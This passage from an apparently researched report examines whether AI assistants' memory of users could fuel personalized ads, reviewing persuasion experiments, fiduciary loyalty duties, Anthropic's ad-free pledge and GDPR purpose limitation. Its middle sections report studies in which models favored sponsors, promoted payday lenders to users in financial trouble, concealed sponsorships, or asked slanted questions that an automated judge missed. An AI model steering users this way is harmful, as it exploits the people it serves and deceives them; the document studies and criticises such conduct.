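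Majority opinion does not settle whether a flow of information is justified. Most users are not behind on rent and could reasonably vote for ads that keep an assistant free and occasionally show them a good pair of boots, while the worst effects fall on the few whose assistants remember debts or an illness. Most people may also dislike a use that does a few of them a great deal of good.

Surveys can still provide some of the facts needed for a judgment under contextual integrity, such as whether people would be less frank if they knew their words could influence ads. In Zappi's poll, 27% said they would pull back from personalization, which suggests that a sizeable minority might be less frank, but nobody has measured whether they actually tell their assistants less.

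## Does knowing the user make persuasion stronger? The experiments

Hitzig objected to ads built on what people tell ChatGPT mainly because of the risk of manipulation. How serious that risk is depends partly on whether knowing a person makes a system better at persuading them. Experiments on language models have had conflicting results, and few involve anything like an assistant's long-term memory.

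### How memory could help a persuader

A lender's ad system could use memory of the user behind on rent in several ways. The ad's topic would be a loan, since the user needs money. Memory could also suggest an argument, since a user with an impatient landlord may care more about getting the money quickly than about the interest rate. If the user has sounded ashamed, a reassuring tone might work best, and the evening before rent is due would be a good time to show the ad. Memory might even include a weakness, such as the user once taking an expensive loan to avoid asking their parents for help.

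*MERIT* (2026) describes a system that uses memory to persuade the same person over several years. It stores past sessions, an estimate of the person's current trust and receptiveness, which strategies have worked on them, and how they negotiate. ChatGPT's ad system, which infers interests from how users react to ads, keeps a much cruder record.

A company can use such knowledge to choose which existing message a person sees, or to write a new message for them. The ad auctions and feeds described earlier mostly choose existing messages. This can raise sales without changing anyone's mind, because the system may find the people who already want a loan. Writing a new message is an attempt to make the same loan more appealing to a particular person, and most of the experiments test this.

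### The Facebook ads of 2017

The best-known evidence from before language models comes from field experiments on Facebook that the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2017. The experiments reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers both used people's likes to pick audiences who were probably extraverted, say, or open to new experiences, and showed them ads written for people of that type. Matched ads got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones.

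The following year, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson pointed out that Facebook had not assigned the ads at random. Within each audience, its delivery system directed each ad toward the people most likely to respond to it, so those who saw a matched ad may have differed from those who saw a mismatched one. Some of the extra purchases could have come from reaching better customers. An advertiser might not care why sales rose, but the results can't establish how much the wording persuaded anyone.

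### Two experiments from 2025

Later researchers avoided this problem by assigning people at random. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

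When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that a participant ended up closer to its side were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people, which means it was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. Without the facts, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Human debaters who received the facts were not detectably more persuasive than those who didn't.

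The 81.2% combines the effect of the facts with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4, though it is often quoted as the effect of personalization. Dividing one estimate by the other (1.812 / 1.219) suggests that the facts alone raised the odds by about 49%. That is still a large effect, but the evidence for it is thin. The P value for this comparison was 0.04, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05, and each group had only 150 debates.

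*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in Science) reports a much larger set of experiments, in which 19 models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Personalization added just 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64).

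The researchers tried three kinds of personalization. In one, they put the participant's initial opinion and explanation of it into the model's instructions. In another, they trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts. In the third, a separate model used all the information to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. None added more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

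### Why the results may differ

| | Salvi and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information supplied | Six demographic facts | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine further facts |
| Headline comparison | Personalized GPT-4 against a human | Personalized models against the same kind of models without personalization |
| Outcome | Odds of higher agreement on a 5-point scale | Average movement on a 100-point scale |
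| Length of contact | About 10 minutes | 9 minutes on average |

The 81.2% and 0.43-point figures measure different things in different units, which explains much of the apparent gap between them. Chance may explain some of the rest, because small experiments often produce large estimates that shrink in larger replications.

The amount of information doesn't explain the gap in any simple way, because the British models had more information about what their participants thought, yet it increased their persuasiveness less. The length of the experiments doesn't explain the gap either, although both were very short compared with months of conversations with an assistant.

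The format may have mattered. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. They suspect that the personal facts helped it choose which issues to raise, since its writing style hardly changed. A debater who can make only a few points benefits from picking the right ones. Some models in the British experiments made more than 25 checkable claims in a conversation, so they could cover most of what a listener might care about without knowing anything about that person. An ad has room for one or two points, so in this respect it is more like the debates.

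The results of other experiments are just as mixed. In seven sub-studies with 1,788 people, Matz, Teeny and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to a psychological profile were more influential than untailored ones, including for consumer products. But in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), an experiment with 407 people about a fictional flood barrier, the most persuasive assistant had a neutral tone and did not tailor its explanations. The tailored versions mentioned the tailoring, with phrases like "Let me explain it based on your background", which may have put people off. An ad chosen from memory would not normally mention it.

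Tailoring an appeal to the wrong sort of person can also make it less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) ran two experiments in which participants read appeals for donations and then divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and charities. Personalized appeals had an advantage in one experiment, and appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse in the other. Assistants do store mistaken inferences, so an advertiser relying on memory would sometimes run less persuasive ads as a result.

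*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, argues that asking which kind of personalization helps, and by how much, is more useful than asking whether it can help, because a system can always ignore what it knows about someone. On this view, Hackenburg and colleagues showed that three particular methods add little to political arguments, but they did not test whether knowing about someone's debts helps to sell them a loan.

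### Choosing a book, and five days with an assistant that remembers

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied persuasion about products rather than opinions. They asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a real catalog, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but didn't promote them, 26.8% of people chose one, not significantly more than the 22.4% who did so with an ordinary search engine. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote sponsored books, 61.2% chose one.

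Personalization was one of the chatbot's most common techniques. It tied sponsored books to what the participant had said far more often than it tied other books, and participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot personalized more. But the researchers did not vary personalization at random, and playing down the alternatives was more strongly associated with sponsored choices. The chatbot also had no memory from before the session.

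The results suggest that a persuasive conversation influences people much more than a good position on the screen. This is somewhat reassuring about ads below an answer. However, the sponsored books were chosen at random, whereas an ad system with memory would promote products that suit the person, or at least ones they are likely to buy. The experiment can't show how well that would work.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing real memory. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to an assistant about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's assistant received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third's had neither. Memory did not make people feel closer to the assistant or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance.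 People whose assistant had memory did accept more of its plausible suggestions, by about half a suggestion on average. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and they made many others, so the result could easily be a fluke.

In another unplanned result that deserves a follow-up, people revealed more about themselves as the days went on. The increase was faster among those whose assistant remembered them, although they did not report opening up more than the others did. If this holds up, memory may help advertisers first by bringing in more information. Jacob Teeny, one of Matz's co-authors, told Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, that a chatbot could prompt people to reveal things that are useful for targeting them. The DeepMind assistant was not trying to sell anything, so the experiment doesn't show what an assistant with a sales target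 would do.

### A half-point effect across ten million people

A small effect can matter a great deal when it reaches enough people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten million people see a loan ad and 2% of them take the loan when the system doesn't use memory. If using memory raises the share to 2.5%, the number of borrowers goes from 200,000 to 250,000. If each of the 50,000 extra loans costs the borrower $300 in fees, the fees on those loans total $15 million.

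The 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured were movement on a scale of opinion, which does not directly measure how many people would buy something, so they are not the same as this half point. Half a point would also be a very large effect for an ad, because most people who see one do nothing. A much smaller increase, from 2% to 2.01%, would still mean 1,000 extra loans.

The average also doesn't show who the extra borrowers are. Memory might make all ten million people slightly more likely to borrow. Or it might affect only 200,000 people who are behind on rent, raising their chance of taking the loan by 25 percentage points. Both cases produce 50,000 extra loans and an average effect of half a point, but in the second, a quarter of the people behind on rent take a loan they would otherwise have done without.

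Persuasion varies between people. In the British experiments, the average effect was 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed, compared with 9.4 overall, though people who disagree also have more room to move. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study in which the effect of deceptive arguments written by AI depended on how much people knew and cared about the topic. Persuasion also varies by subject. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), AI manipulation worked best in finance, less well in public policy and worst in health. The researchers caution that the comparison material for health was unusually convincing, which may explain part of the difference.

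None of these results shows that memory has a large effect on people in financial trouble, but the existing experiments would probably have missed such an effect. If 2% of the 992 people in the DeepMind study were behind on rent, that would be about 20 people, or roughly seven per group.

A suitable experiment would recruit people behind on rent and randomly decide whether memory could influence their ads, keeping the pool of available ads the same. It would record who borrowed, what the loan cost and whether they were still behind six months later. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in borrowing from 2% to 3%, it would need about 3,800 people in each group, which is a lot for a university but very few for OpenAI or Meta. A company that already uses memory for ads could stop doing so for a random half of the participants, so the experiment wouldn't require anyone to steer people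 toward bad loans.

### Relevant information and exploitation of need

Even if knowing the user made persuasion much stronger, that alone would not prove that anything was wrong. Suppose an assistant remembers that a user is behind on rent, and an ad tells the user that the city's rent-relief fund closes on Friday. Half the people who see such an ad might apply. The ad works because it gives them a good reason to act, and most would be grateful for it.

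Suppose the system uses the same memory to show a cash-advance ad at 11 p.m. the night before rent is due: "Don't lose your home. Approved in four minutes." Every word could be true, but the ad works because the user is frightened and has no time to compare lenders, which also lets the lender charge more. Persuasion becomes exploitation when it relies on a person's need or distress to get them to accept terms they would reject if they had a fair chance to consider the alternatives.

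All selling responds to need, as a defender of advertising could point out. Grocers advertise to hungry people, and a plumber's ad is most useful to someone with a flooded kitchen. A rule against ever using need would also block the rent-relief ad. One test is whether the offer is still fair once the need has passed, as a plumber's fair price is after the kitchen is dry. A loan ad can pass if it states the full cost, the terms are ones a calm borrower might accept, and the user can wait until the next day to decide.

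One practical check is whether people stand by a choice after they learn how someone influenced it. In the e-book experiment, participants could keep their book or take a dollar, and could choose again after the researchers explained the promotion. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points among people the chatbot had actively persuaded and about one point among those who used search. The check is imperfect because people sometimes defend bad purchases and regret good ones, and a borrower may not discover the cost of a loan for months.

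### How far the results apply to ads and feeds

The experiments probably overstate how much memory would help in wording an ordinary ad. Most of the large effects come from conversations, and an ad or a reel can't answer objections the way a chatbot can. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with two GPT models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

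In other ways, the experiments may understate the effect of memory. Most use a few demographic facts or a single opinion, while an assistant may know about a person's plans, fears and finances. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), a study of how AI agents affect the variety of people's choices, used a prompt that turns someone's real ChatGPT messages into a psychological profile of up to 20 lines, covering what they talk about and how they write. No published experiment appears to have used such a profile to choose the ads or feed items that people see over several months. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly tested personalization, and most tested one-off encounters.

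Persuasion also fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with AI moved people's attitudes by 12.9 points at first, but by only 1.9 points five to ten months later. This matters more for politics than for loans, because a voter has to stay persuaded until election day and a borrower only until they sign. An ad system with memory can also show another ad the next day, and a different one if the user ignored the first.

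## Whom the assistant serves: loyalty, conflicts of interest and reuse that helps the user

A good financial adviser can be very persuasive because they know a client's debts, plans and fears. Professions that depend on such confidences let their members learn this information but restrict how they may use it, especially for their own gain.

Suppose the user who is behind on rent goes to a human budget adviser, whose cousin runs a loan company and pays the adviser $50 for each new borrower. If the adviser recommended the company, they would be using what the user confided to earn $50. That would breach a duty of loyalty, the obligation to act in another person's interest and not to use their trust against them.

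The duty can be strict or mild. Under trust law's strict no-profit rule, a trustee who earns money from the position without the beneficiary's informed consent has to hand it over, even if the beneficiary lost nothing. A milder no-harm rule would let the adviser keep the $50 if the loan was good for the client. For an assistant, the no-profit rule would forbid any paid ad chosen from memory without the user's informed consent, even for something useful. The no-harm rule would forbid only ads that work against the user.

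A practical advantage of the strict rule is that clients don't have to prove harm. They can rarely tell whether a loan was the best one available, and the adviser, who may be able to tell, has $50 at stake. If proof were required, many disloyal advisers would keep what they gained.

Users have reason to expect loyalty from an assistant because they tell it private details, such as how much rent they owe. A company could object that nobody hired its assistant as a trustee, and that few readers feel betrayed when a newspaper prints advice on debt next to ads for banks. But those readers haven't told the newspaper about their own debts. Offering the assistant for free also makes little difference, since a lawyer who takes a case for free owes the client the same loyalty as any other lawyer.

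### What an assistant asks, stores and recommends

OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Even if OpenAI keeps that promise, a company that earns money from memory has a reason to prefer some memories to others, and this could change the assistant in less visible ways.

An assistant can influence what a user buys through its choice of questions. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with simulated shoppers. In one example, two pairs of headphones have the same battery life, but pair A is much better on another feature and pair B is much more comfortable. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about the other feature truthfully answers "comfort", and the assistant recommends pair B, which suits them worse.

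The same language model wrote the questions and made the recommendations, but it didn't know who the sponsor was when it recommended a product. Across 40 cases, the shopper ended up with the sponsor's product 40% of the time after a neutral question. The rate was the same when the model knew, while writing the question, that the platform benefited from one product but was told to stay helpful. It rose to 70% when the model was told to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's. These slanted questions made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none. An AI judge reviewed 20 of the recommendations that followed them and found all 20 consistent with what the shopper had said, although it flagged the questions as one-sided. Someone who audited only the recommendations could therefore miss the problem.

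The study doesn't show that any company asks slanted questions, and the mild incentive had no effect. But researchers are already working out how to sell an assistant's questions. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang, 2025), which has a co-author at Google, proposes auctions in which advertisers bid for the follow-up prompts an assistant offers, such as "Are you a beginner runner?" That question could help both the runner and the shoe shop. "Do you need money before Friday?" would help a lender, and if the assistant remembered the answer, other lenders could benefit later.

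Ads could also affect what an assistant stores, though this is conjecture because no published experiment appears to have tested it. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT initiated 96% of memory entries itself, so its design largely determines what it keeps. To help a user budget, it needs the rent amount and due date. An ad system might get more from "afraid of eviction, has borrowed before". Advertisers may also have a use for the information for longer. Once the user has a new job and has paid the overdue rent, the assistant can forget the debt, but a lender might still pay to reach someone who has fallen behind before.

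Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that an assistant's memory matters for loyalty because people forget most of what they say, while a company can keep and search all of it. This gives the company power over the user, even though the history is one they share. Dorri and Zwick predict worse effects for people under financial stress or with poor digital skills. They offer no data, but anyone could begin to test the idea by holding identical conversations in ChatGPT accounts with and without ads and comparing the memories.

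Advertising could also affect recommendations through how a company trains its assistant, though nobody has shown that this has happened. There is much better evidence that models will favor a sponsor when their instructions encourage it.

### Experiments on sponsored answers

Microsoft already had ads in its Copilot chatbot in November 2024, before ChatGPT had any. That month, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* described Microsoft's plans for an ad format that would draw on the whole session instead of just the latest message.

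In the first detailed experiment, *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inferred a profile of each user from their chats and worked matching products into its replies. They gave 179 people about half an hour of tasks, such as planning meals. Some participants saw no ads, some saw unlabeled ads, and some saw replies with a small "Sponsored" link.

About half of the people who had the link didn't notice it. Participants rated replies with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads, but once they learned about the ads, they tended to find them manipulative. Hardly anyone clicked the link, and several people asked the chatbot about the ads instead. The six groups had only about 30 people each, and the chatbot advertised far more often than a company probably would. Still, the study was early evidence that a label designed for web pages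 might not work in a conversation.

The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues tested labels on a larger scale. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favored. The last column gives the average share of these guesses that were correct, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system treated sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
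|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot promoted them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promoted them and tried to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels helped people spot promoted books, but the small drop in the number of people who chose a promoted book could be due to chance. When the chatbot hid its aim, it persuaded fewer people, though still many more than the search engine did, and hardly anyone could tell which books it had promoted.

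People seemed about equally happy with their books across the groups, which a defender of sponsored answers could cite. Before they learned about the promotion, between 30% and 39% of each group kept their book instead of taking a dollar, with no significant differences. But these were cheap e-books from lists of readers' favorites, so even a biased recommendation was unlikely to do much harm, whereas a recommendation for a bad loan could.

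In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models, without human participants, as travel assistants choosing between a sponsoring airline's flight and another at about half the price. The instructions encouraged the models to favor the sponsor but didn't require it. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. In a second test, customers asked to book with another airline. When models brought up the sponsor's flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

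Another of their tests resembles the job-loss example. A customer in serious financial trouble asks for advice, and the model has instructions to promote payday lenders when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". Despite that condition, all the other models promoted the lenders in more than 60% of trials, compared with at most 1% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The OpenAI models promoted payday loans in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers searched the answers for keywords, so a warning against payday loans would also have counted as promotion. They checked 30 answers by hand and put this error below 2%, but 30 answers are too few to establish such a low rate.

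They also found a simple defense, which was to ask for a neutral comparison table first. When the customer did this, the open models recommended the sponsored flight only 1.0% of the time, down from 46.9%. But people have to suspect bias before they think to ask, and in the e-book experiment only 22% of the people the chatbot openly steered reported noticing any.

None of these experiments involved long-term memory, but Wu and colleagues came closest by giving the models details that hinted at how well off the customer was. Memory could supply such details months after a user mentioned them. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of richer customers and 48.6% of poorer ones. This difference favored poorer customers, but in some tests, some models recommended the sponsored flight more often to poorer customers than to richer ones.

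The experiments show how much a model's behavior depends on its instructions, which users normally can't see. They don't describe ChatGPT's current ads, which appear below the answers. Newer models have replaced most of those tested and may behave differently.

### Would a legal duty of loyalty forbid reuse?

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has proposed that the law treat online companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries", which would owe their users versions of the duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty that doctors, lawyers and accountants owe their clients. *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014) presents the idea partly as a way to protect privacy without violating the First Amendment, since the law can stop a lawyer from revealing a client's secrets even though it protects free speech.

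Balkin (2020), in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, bases digital companies' fiduciary duties on people's dependence on these companies and vulnerability to them. He argues that companies use personal data to predict and control what people do, and to sell others access to those people. His argument fits a loan ad chosen using an assistant's memory well, because the lender pays to reach the user but never sees the user's data.

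Balkin's proposal is closer to the no-harm rule than to the no-profit rule. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2015) aims to prevent "overreaching by online enterprises" but accepts that they will make some money from personal data. On this view, Meta could probably use a conversation about hiking to choose an ad for boots, but using a conversation about unpaid rent to sell an exploitative loan would be a breach.

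In the best-known critique, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Khan and Pozen object that directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are, already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. A duty to users that forbids profitable ads would therefore set users against shareholders, while one that leaves the ad business largely intact would achieve little. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) quotes their conclusion that Balkin's model would solve no more than "a small fraction of the problems" that online platforms cause.

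The conflict with shareholders is probably the weaker part of this objection. Directors have to obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable. If a statute required loyalty to users, complying would be a cost of doing business, like paying the minimum wage. Investment firms with shareholders already owe fiduciary duties to their clients. The objection is stronger while no such law exists, because directors who gave up profitable ads would have to defend the decision as good for the company.

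The worry that the duty would achieve little is harder to answer. Courts could reduce a vague duty to a ban on outright cheating, and companies could then advertise themselves as loyal. Khan and Pozen fear that the model would encourage complacency about the power of large platforms and crowd out stronger regulation. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove replied on his blog, TeachPrivacy, that they had taken the idea "far too literally". His version adapts concepts from fiduciary law to privacy without applying that law directly.

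Richards and Hartzog (2020), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, want a stronger duty than Balkin does. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in a notice with the same title, describes their proposal as a "no conflict" rule to reduce self-dealing with people's data and online experiences. According to The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty*, they argue that people relate to online services more like close friends than like other businesses. That is harder to believe about Facebook than about an assistant that listens to someone's money troubles and helps them plan.

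Hartzog and Richards (2022), in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, would add specific rules for collection, personalization, gatekeeping, influencing and mediation to keep a duty of data loyalty from being too vague. Richards, Hartzog and Francis (2023), in *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty*, built on existing rules and bipartisan proposals to show that a data loyalty law is feasible.

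A no-conflict rule would forbid more reuse than Balkin's model, because it is based on the company's incentives as well as the harm to the user. It would count against a paid loan ad chosen using the assistant's memory, even if the loan was reasonable. It wouldn't rule out reuse that doesn't benefit the company. Paid ads that help the user are a difficult case, because the company's interest and the user's happen to coincide. A specific rule on personalization could settle such cases, for example by letting companies use memory to decide which ads to withhold but not which to show.

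### Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads

A company can also avoid the conflict by refusing ads. On February 4, 2026, five days before ads appeared in ChatGPT, Anthropic announced that its assistant Claude would remain ad-free. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers, and product placements that users didn't ask for.

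Anthropic gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the cause, but ads would also give it a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic objects even to ads kept separate from the assistant's answers, since they would reward the company for keeping people in the app when a short conversation might help them more. It accepts that opt-in ads might avoid some of these problems but argues that advertising tends to expand once a company depends on it. Hitzig objected to ChatGPT's ads on similar grounds.

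The announcement also served Anthropic's commercial interests. Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it had no ad income from Claude to give up, and the promise set it apart from its main rival. Slashdot's *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free* noted that the pledge came only days after OpenAI had announced its own plans for ads. Anthropic's commercial interests don't make its reasons wrong, and they give it an incentive to keep the promise, at least while doing so is profitable.

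The commitment isn't permanent, since Anthropic says it will be transparent about its reasons if it needs to revisit the approach. The announcement also doesn't mention memory, so it would not clearly stop Anthropic from using what Claude remembers to decide whom to offer a paid plan, for example. Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings that users initiate, but doesn't say whether Anthropic could take a commission from the seller.

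The promise covers conversations with Claude, but not necessarily everything that other companies build with Anthropic's models. Salvi and colleagues instructed five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, to promote sponsored books, and Claude's persuasiveness didn't differ significantly from the others'. The same model had almost always refused to promote payday lenders, so its refusals seem to have depended on likely harm rather than sponsorship.

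### Uses of memory that could pass a loyalty test

The best argument for using memory in other products starts with uses that clearly help the user. The two loyalty rules lead to the same conclusion about some of these uses and to different conclusions about others.

| Use of memory | No-profit rule | No-harm rule |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the assistant to send their clothing sizes to a shop | Allowed, unless the company takes a secret commission | Allowed |
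| The company hides gambling ads from someone in recovery | Allowed | Allowed |
| The company shows a paid ad for a good, cheap budgeting app | Allowed only with informed consent | Allowed |
| The company shows a paid ad for a loan that exploits the user's arrears | Allowed only with informed consent | Forbidden |

Sending the sizes isn't strictly reuse, because the user asked for the transfer. But it shows that letting another product use an assistant's memory isn't wrong in itself. In terms of contextual integrity, the information flows to a new recipient, and the user has chosen both the recipient and the purpose.

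A loyal assistant would still send only what the shop needs. Suppose it remembers that the user wears a medium and can spend up to $120 on a jacket. The shop needs the size, but if the assistant also sends the budget, the shop can show the user jackets at $119. The conflict of interest also returns if the user lets the assistant choose the shop and the company earns more from some shops than from others.

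A user who is behind on rent could ask the assistant to fill in an application for rent relief with their income, arrears and the date they lost their job. A lender would like to exploit the same sensitive information, but here it could save the user hours of work at a bad time. Users could also request targeting, such as offers on children's shoes in a particular size for under $30. A ban on every use of memory outside the assistant would block both uses.

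Protective exclusions are uses of memory that keep harmful ads or posts away from a person. Someone recovering from a gambling problem might mention it while asking for help planning their evenings. The company could then hide betting ads from them in the assistant and in its other apps. It might lose money, since a casino could have been the highest bidder, so there is little reason to suspect self-dealing. Mistakes also do little harm, because someone wrongly excluded only misses some casino ads. The same reasoning supports OpenAI's use of predicted age to withhold ads from minors.

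Using memory to exclude people from ads has its own risks. A casino might want to target the people on a list of those who shouldn't see gambling ads. The assistant could reduce this risk by telling the ad system only "no gambling ads", without the reason, especially if anyone could turn on the same setting. Companies could also call an exclusion protective when it isn't. Hiding ads for better apartments from someone behind on rent might spare them disappointment, but it could also keep them from finding a cheaper home. A good check is whether the person would want the exclusion if asked. No published trial appears to have tested whether exclusions drawn from an assistant's memory help people in recovery.

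### Do personalized ads pay for free access?

The most important argument for reuse is that it could help pay for free access. Anthropic concedes that advertising allows services such as email and social media to be free. A person who has lost their job may need an assistant more than most subscribers do, and losing access to it could harm them more than a few unwanted ads. Loyalty also doesn't require working for free, since human advisers can charge fees as long as they are open about them.

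But contextual ads also bring in money, so the relevant figure is how much memory adds to that revenue. Studies of older web advertising disagree widely on how much tracking adds. *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019) found that a media company earned only about 4% more from an ad when a tracking cookie was available. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Garrett Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) found that ads shown to Americans who had opted out of behavioral targeting earned 52% less than comparable ads shown to those who had not.

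By the end of August, ChatGPT's ads were earning $1 billion a year. If all of that money came from personalized ads, doing without personalization would cost OpenAI about $38 million a year on the first estimate and $520 million on the second. The true cost may be closer to the lower figure, because a conversation already reveals much more about what someone wants than a web page does. This is a guess, and OpenAI is in a much better position to check it because it runs ads both with and without memory.

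The benefit to users is also uncertain. Personalized ads can save people time and introduce them to things they wouldn't have thought to look for. But *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2023) found that targeted ads tended to offer products from lower-quality sellers, and at higher prices, than people could find by searching. There appears to be no comparable study of ads chosen from an assistant's memory.

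If targeted ads fund a free assistant, it also matters who ends up paying for them. A lender that buys ads has to recover the cost from its borrowers. If the assistant's memory helps the lender find people who are behind on rent, some of them pay for the free assistant through their loan fees. An audit of ChatGPT's ads found that accounts associated with lower incomes were more likely to see ads at all. An ad for hiking boots raises less of a problem, since the buyer can usually afford the boots and gets something they want.

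Even under the no-profit rule, a company could fund free access with ads chosen from memory if users gave informed consent. It would have to tell them what it remembers, which kinds of advertisers benefit and what users would lose by refusing. The consent would mean little unless users who refused still had a useful assistant. OpenAI already comes fairly close to this in Britain, where people can decline personalized ads and keep using ChatGPT with generic ones. A user two months behind on rent could decline them and still get help with a budget, while an ad for saucepans under the dinner ideas helped pay for the service.

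## European rules on using data for a new purpose

European courts require Facebook to get users' consent for personalized ads. The no-profit rule would require much the same, but the courts imposed no duty of loyalty. They relied on the GDPR, which also covers what an assistant stores about people in the EU.

### A purpose and a legal basis

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires a company to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to process it further in a way incompatible with them. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) point out that this rule, known as purpose limitation, permits some changes of purpose under narrow conditions.

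A company also needs a legal basis for what it does with the data. Article 6(1) lists six, of which three are realistic for ads: the person's consent, necessity for a contract with them, and the company's legitimate interests, provided the person's interests don't override the company's.

A company may store a user's rent because it needs the figure to provide a budget the user asked for. To use the figure later for a loan ad, the company must show both that this new purpose is compatible with the original one and that it has a legal basis for the ad. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection regulators, warned in 2013 that a company cannot make an incompatible use lawful simply by finding a new legal basis. It was interpreting the law that preceded the GDPR.

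Under the GDPR, a company can skip the compatibility test in Article 6(4) if the user consents to the new purpose or a specific law provides for it. It is less clear whether a company that passes the test also needs a new legal basis. The GDPR's preamble suggests that it doesn't, but the data protection lawyer Thomas Helbing stresses in *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* that the article is only a compatibility test, not a legal basis.

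A company can also avoid the test by naming advertising as a purpose before the user types anything. Advertising is then not a new purpose for that conversation, though the company still needs a legal basis for it. Purpose limitation therefore protects people most when a company wants to use information it already holds for a new purpose, such as using chats from before an assistant had ads to target advertising.

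The rule applies even if the data never leaves the organization. The Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects’ data and GDPR* describes an Irish case in which an employer used security camera footage in disciplinary proceedings against a worker. The court treated this as further processing for a different purpose, even though the employer already had the footage.

### The compatibility test and the unpaid rent

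Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging a new purpose. Suppose a user told an assistant about their rent when the company's only stated purpose was to provide the assistant. The company now wants to use this information in its social media app to show either a lender's ad or a post about a rent-relief fund.

| Factor | Lender's ad | Post about rent relief |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Weak: both concern money, but the ad serves the lender | Closer: both help with the overdue rent |
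| Context of collection | The user was asking a helper for a budget and had no reason to expect the ad | The same, though the user might mind the surprise less |
| Nature of the data | Debt and job loss, which are revealing but not special categories | The same |
| Consequences | Possibly an expensive loan | Possibly help with the rent, or embarrassment if someone else sees the post |
| Safeguards | Keeping the user's name from the lender doesn't protect them from a bad loan | The company could show the post once and then delete the label it used |

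A shared topic is probably not enough to satisfy the first factor. In a 2022 case about the Hungarian internet provider Digi, the EU's Court of Justice looked for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the old and new purposes. It suggested that copying customers' records to test and repair a system had such a link to serving those customers. By that standard, using old conversations to fix a fault in an assistant's memory would be much easier to defend than using them to sell loans.

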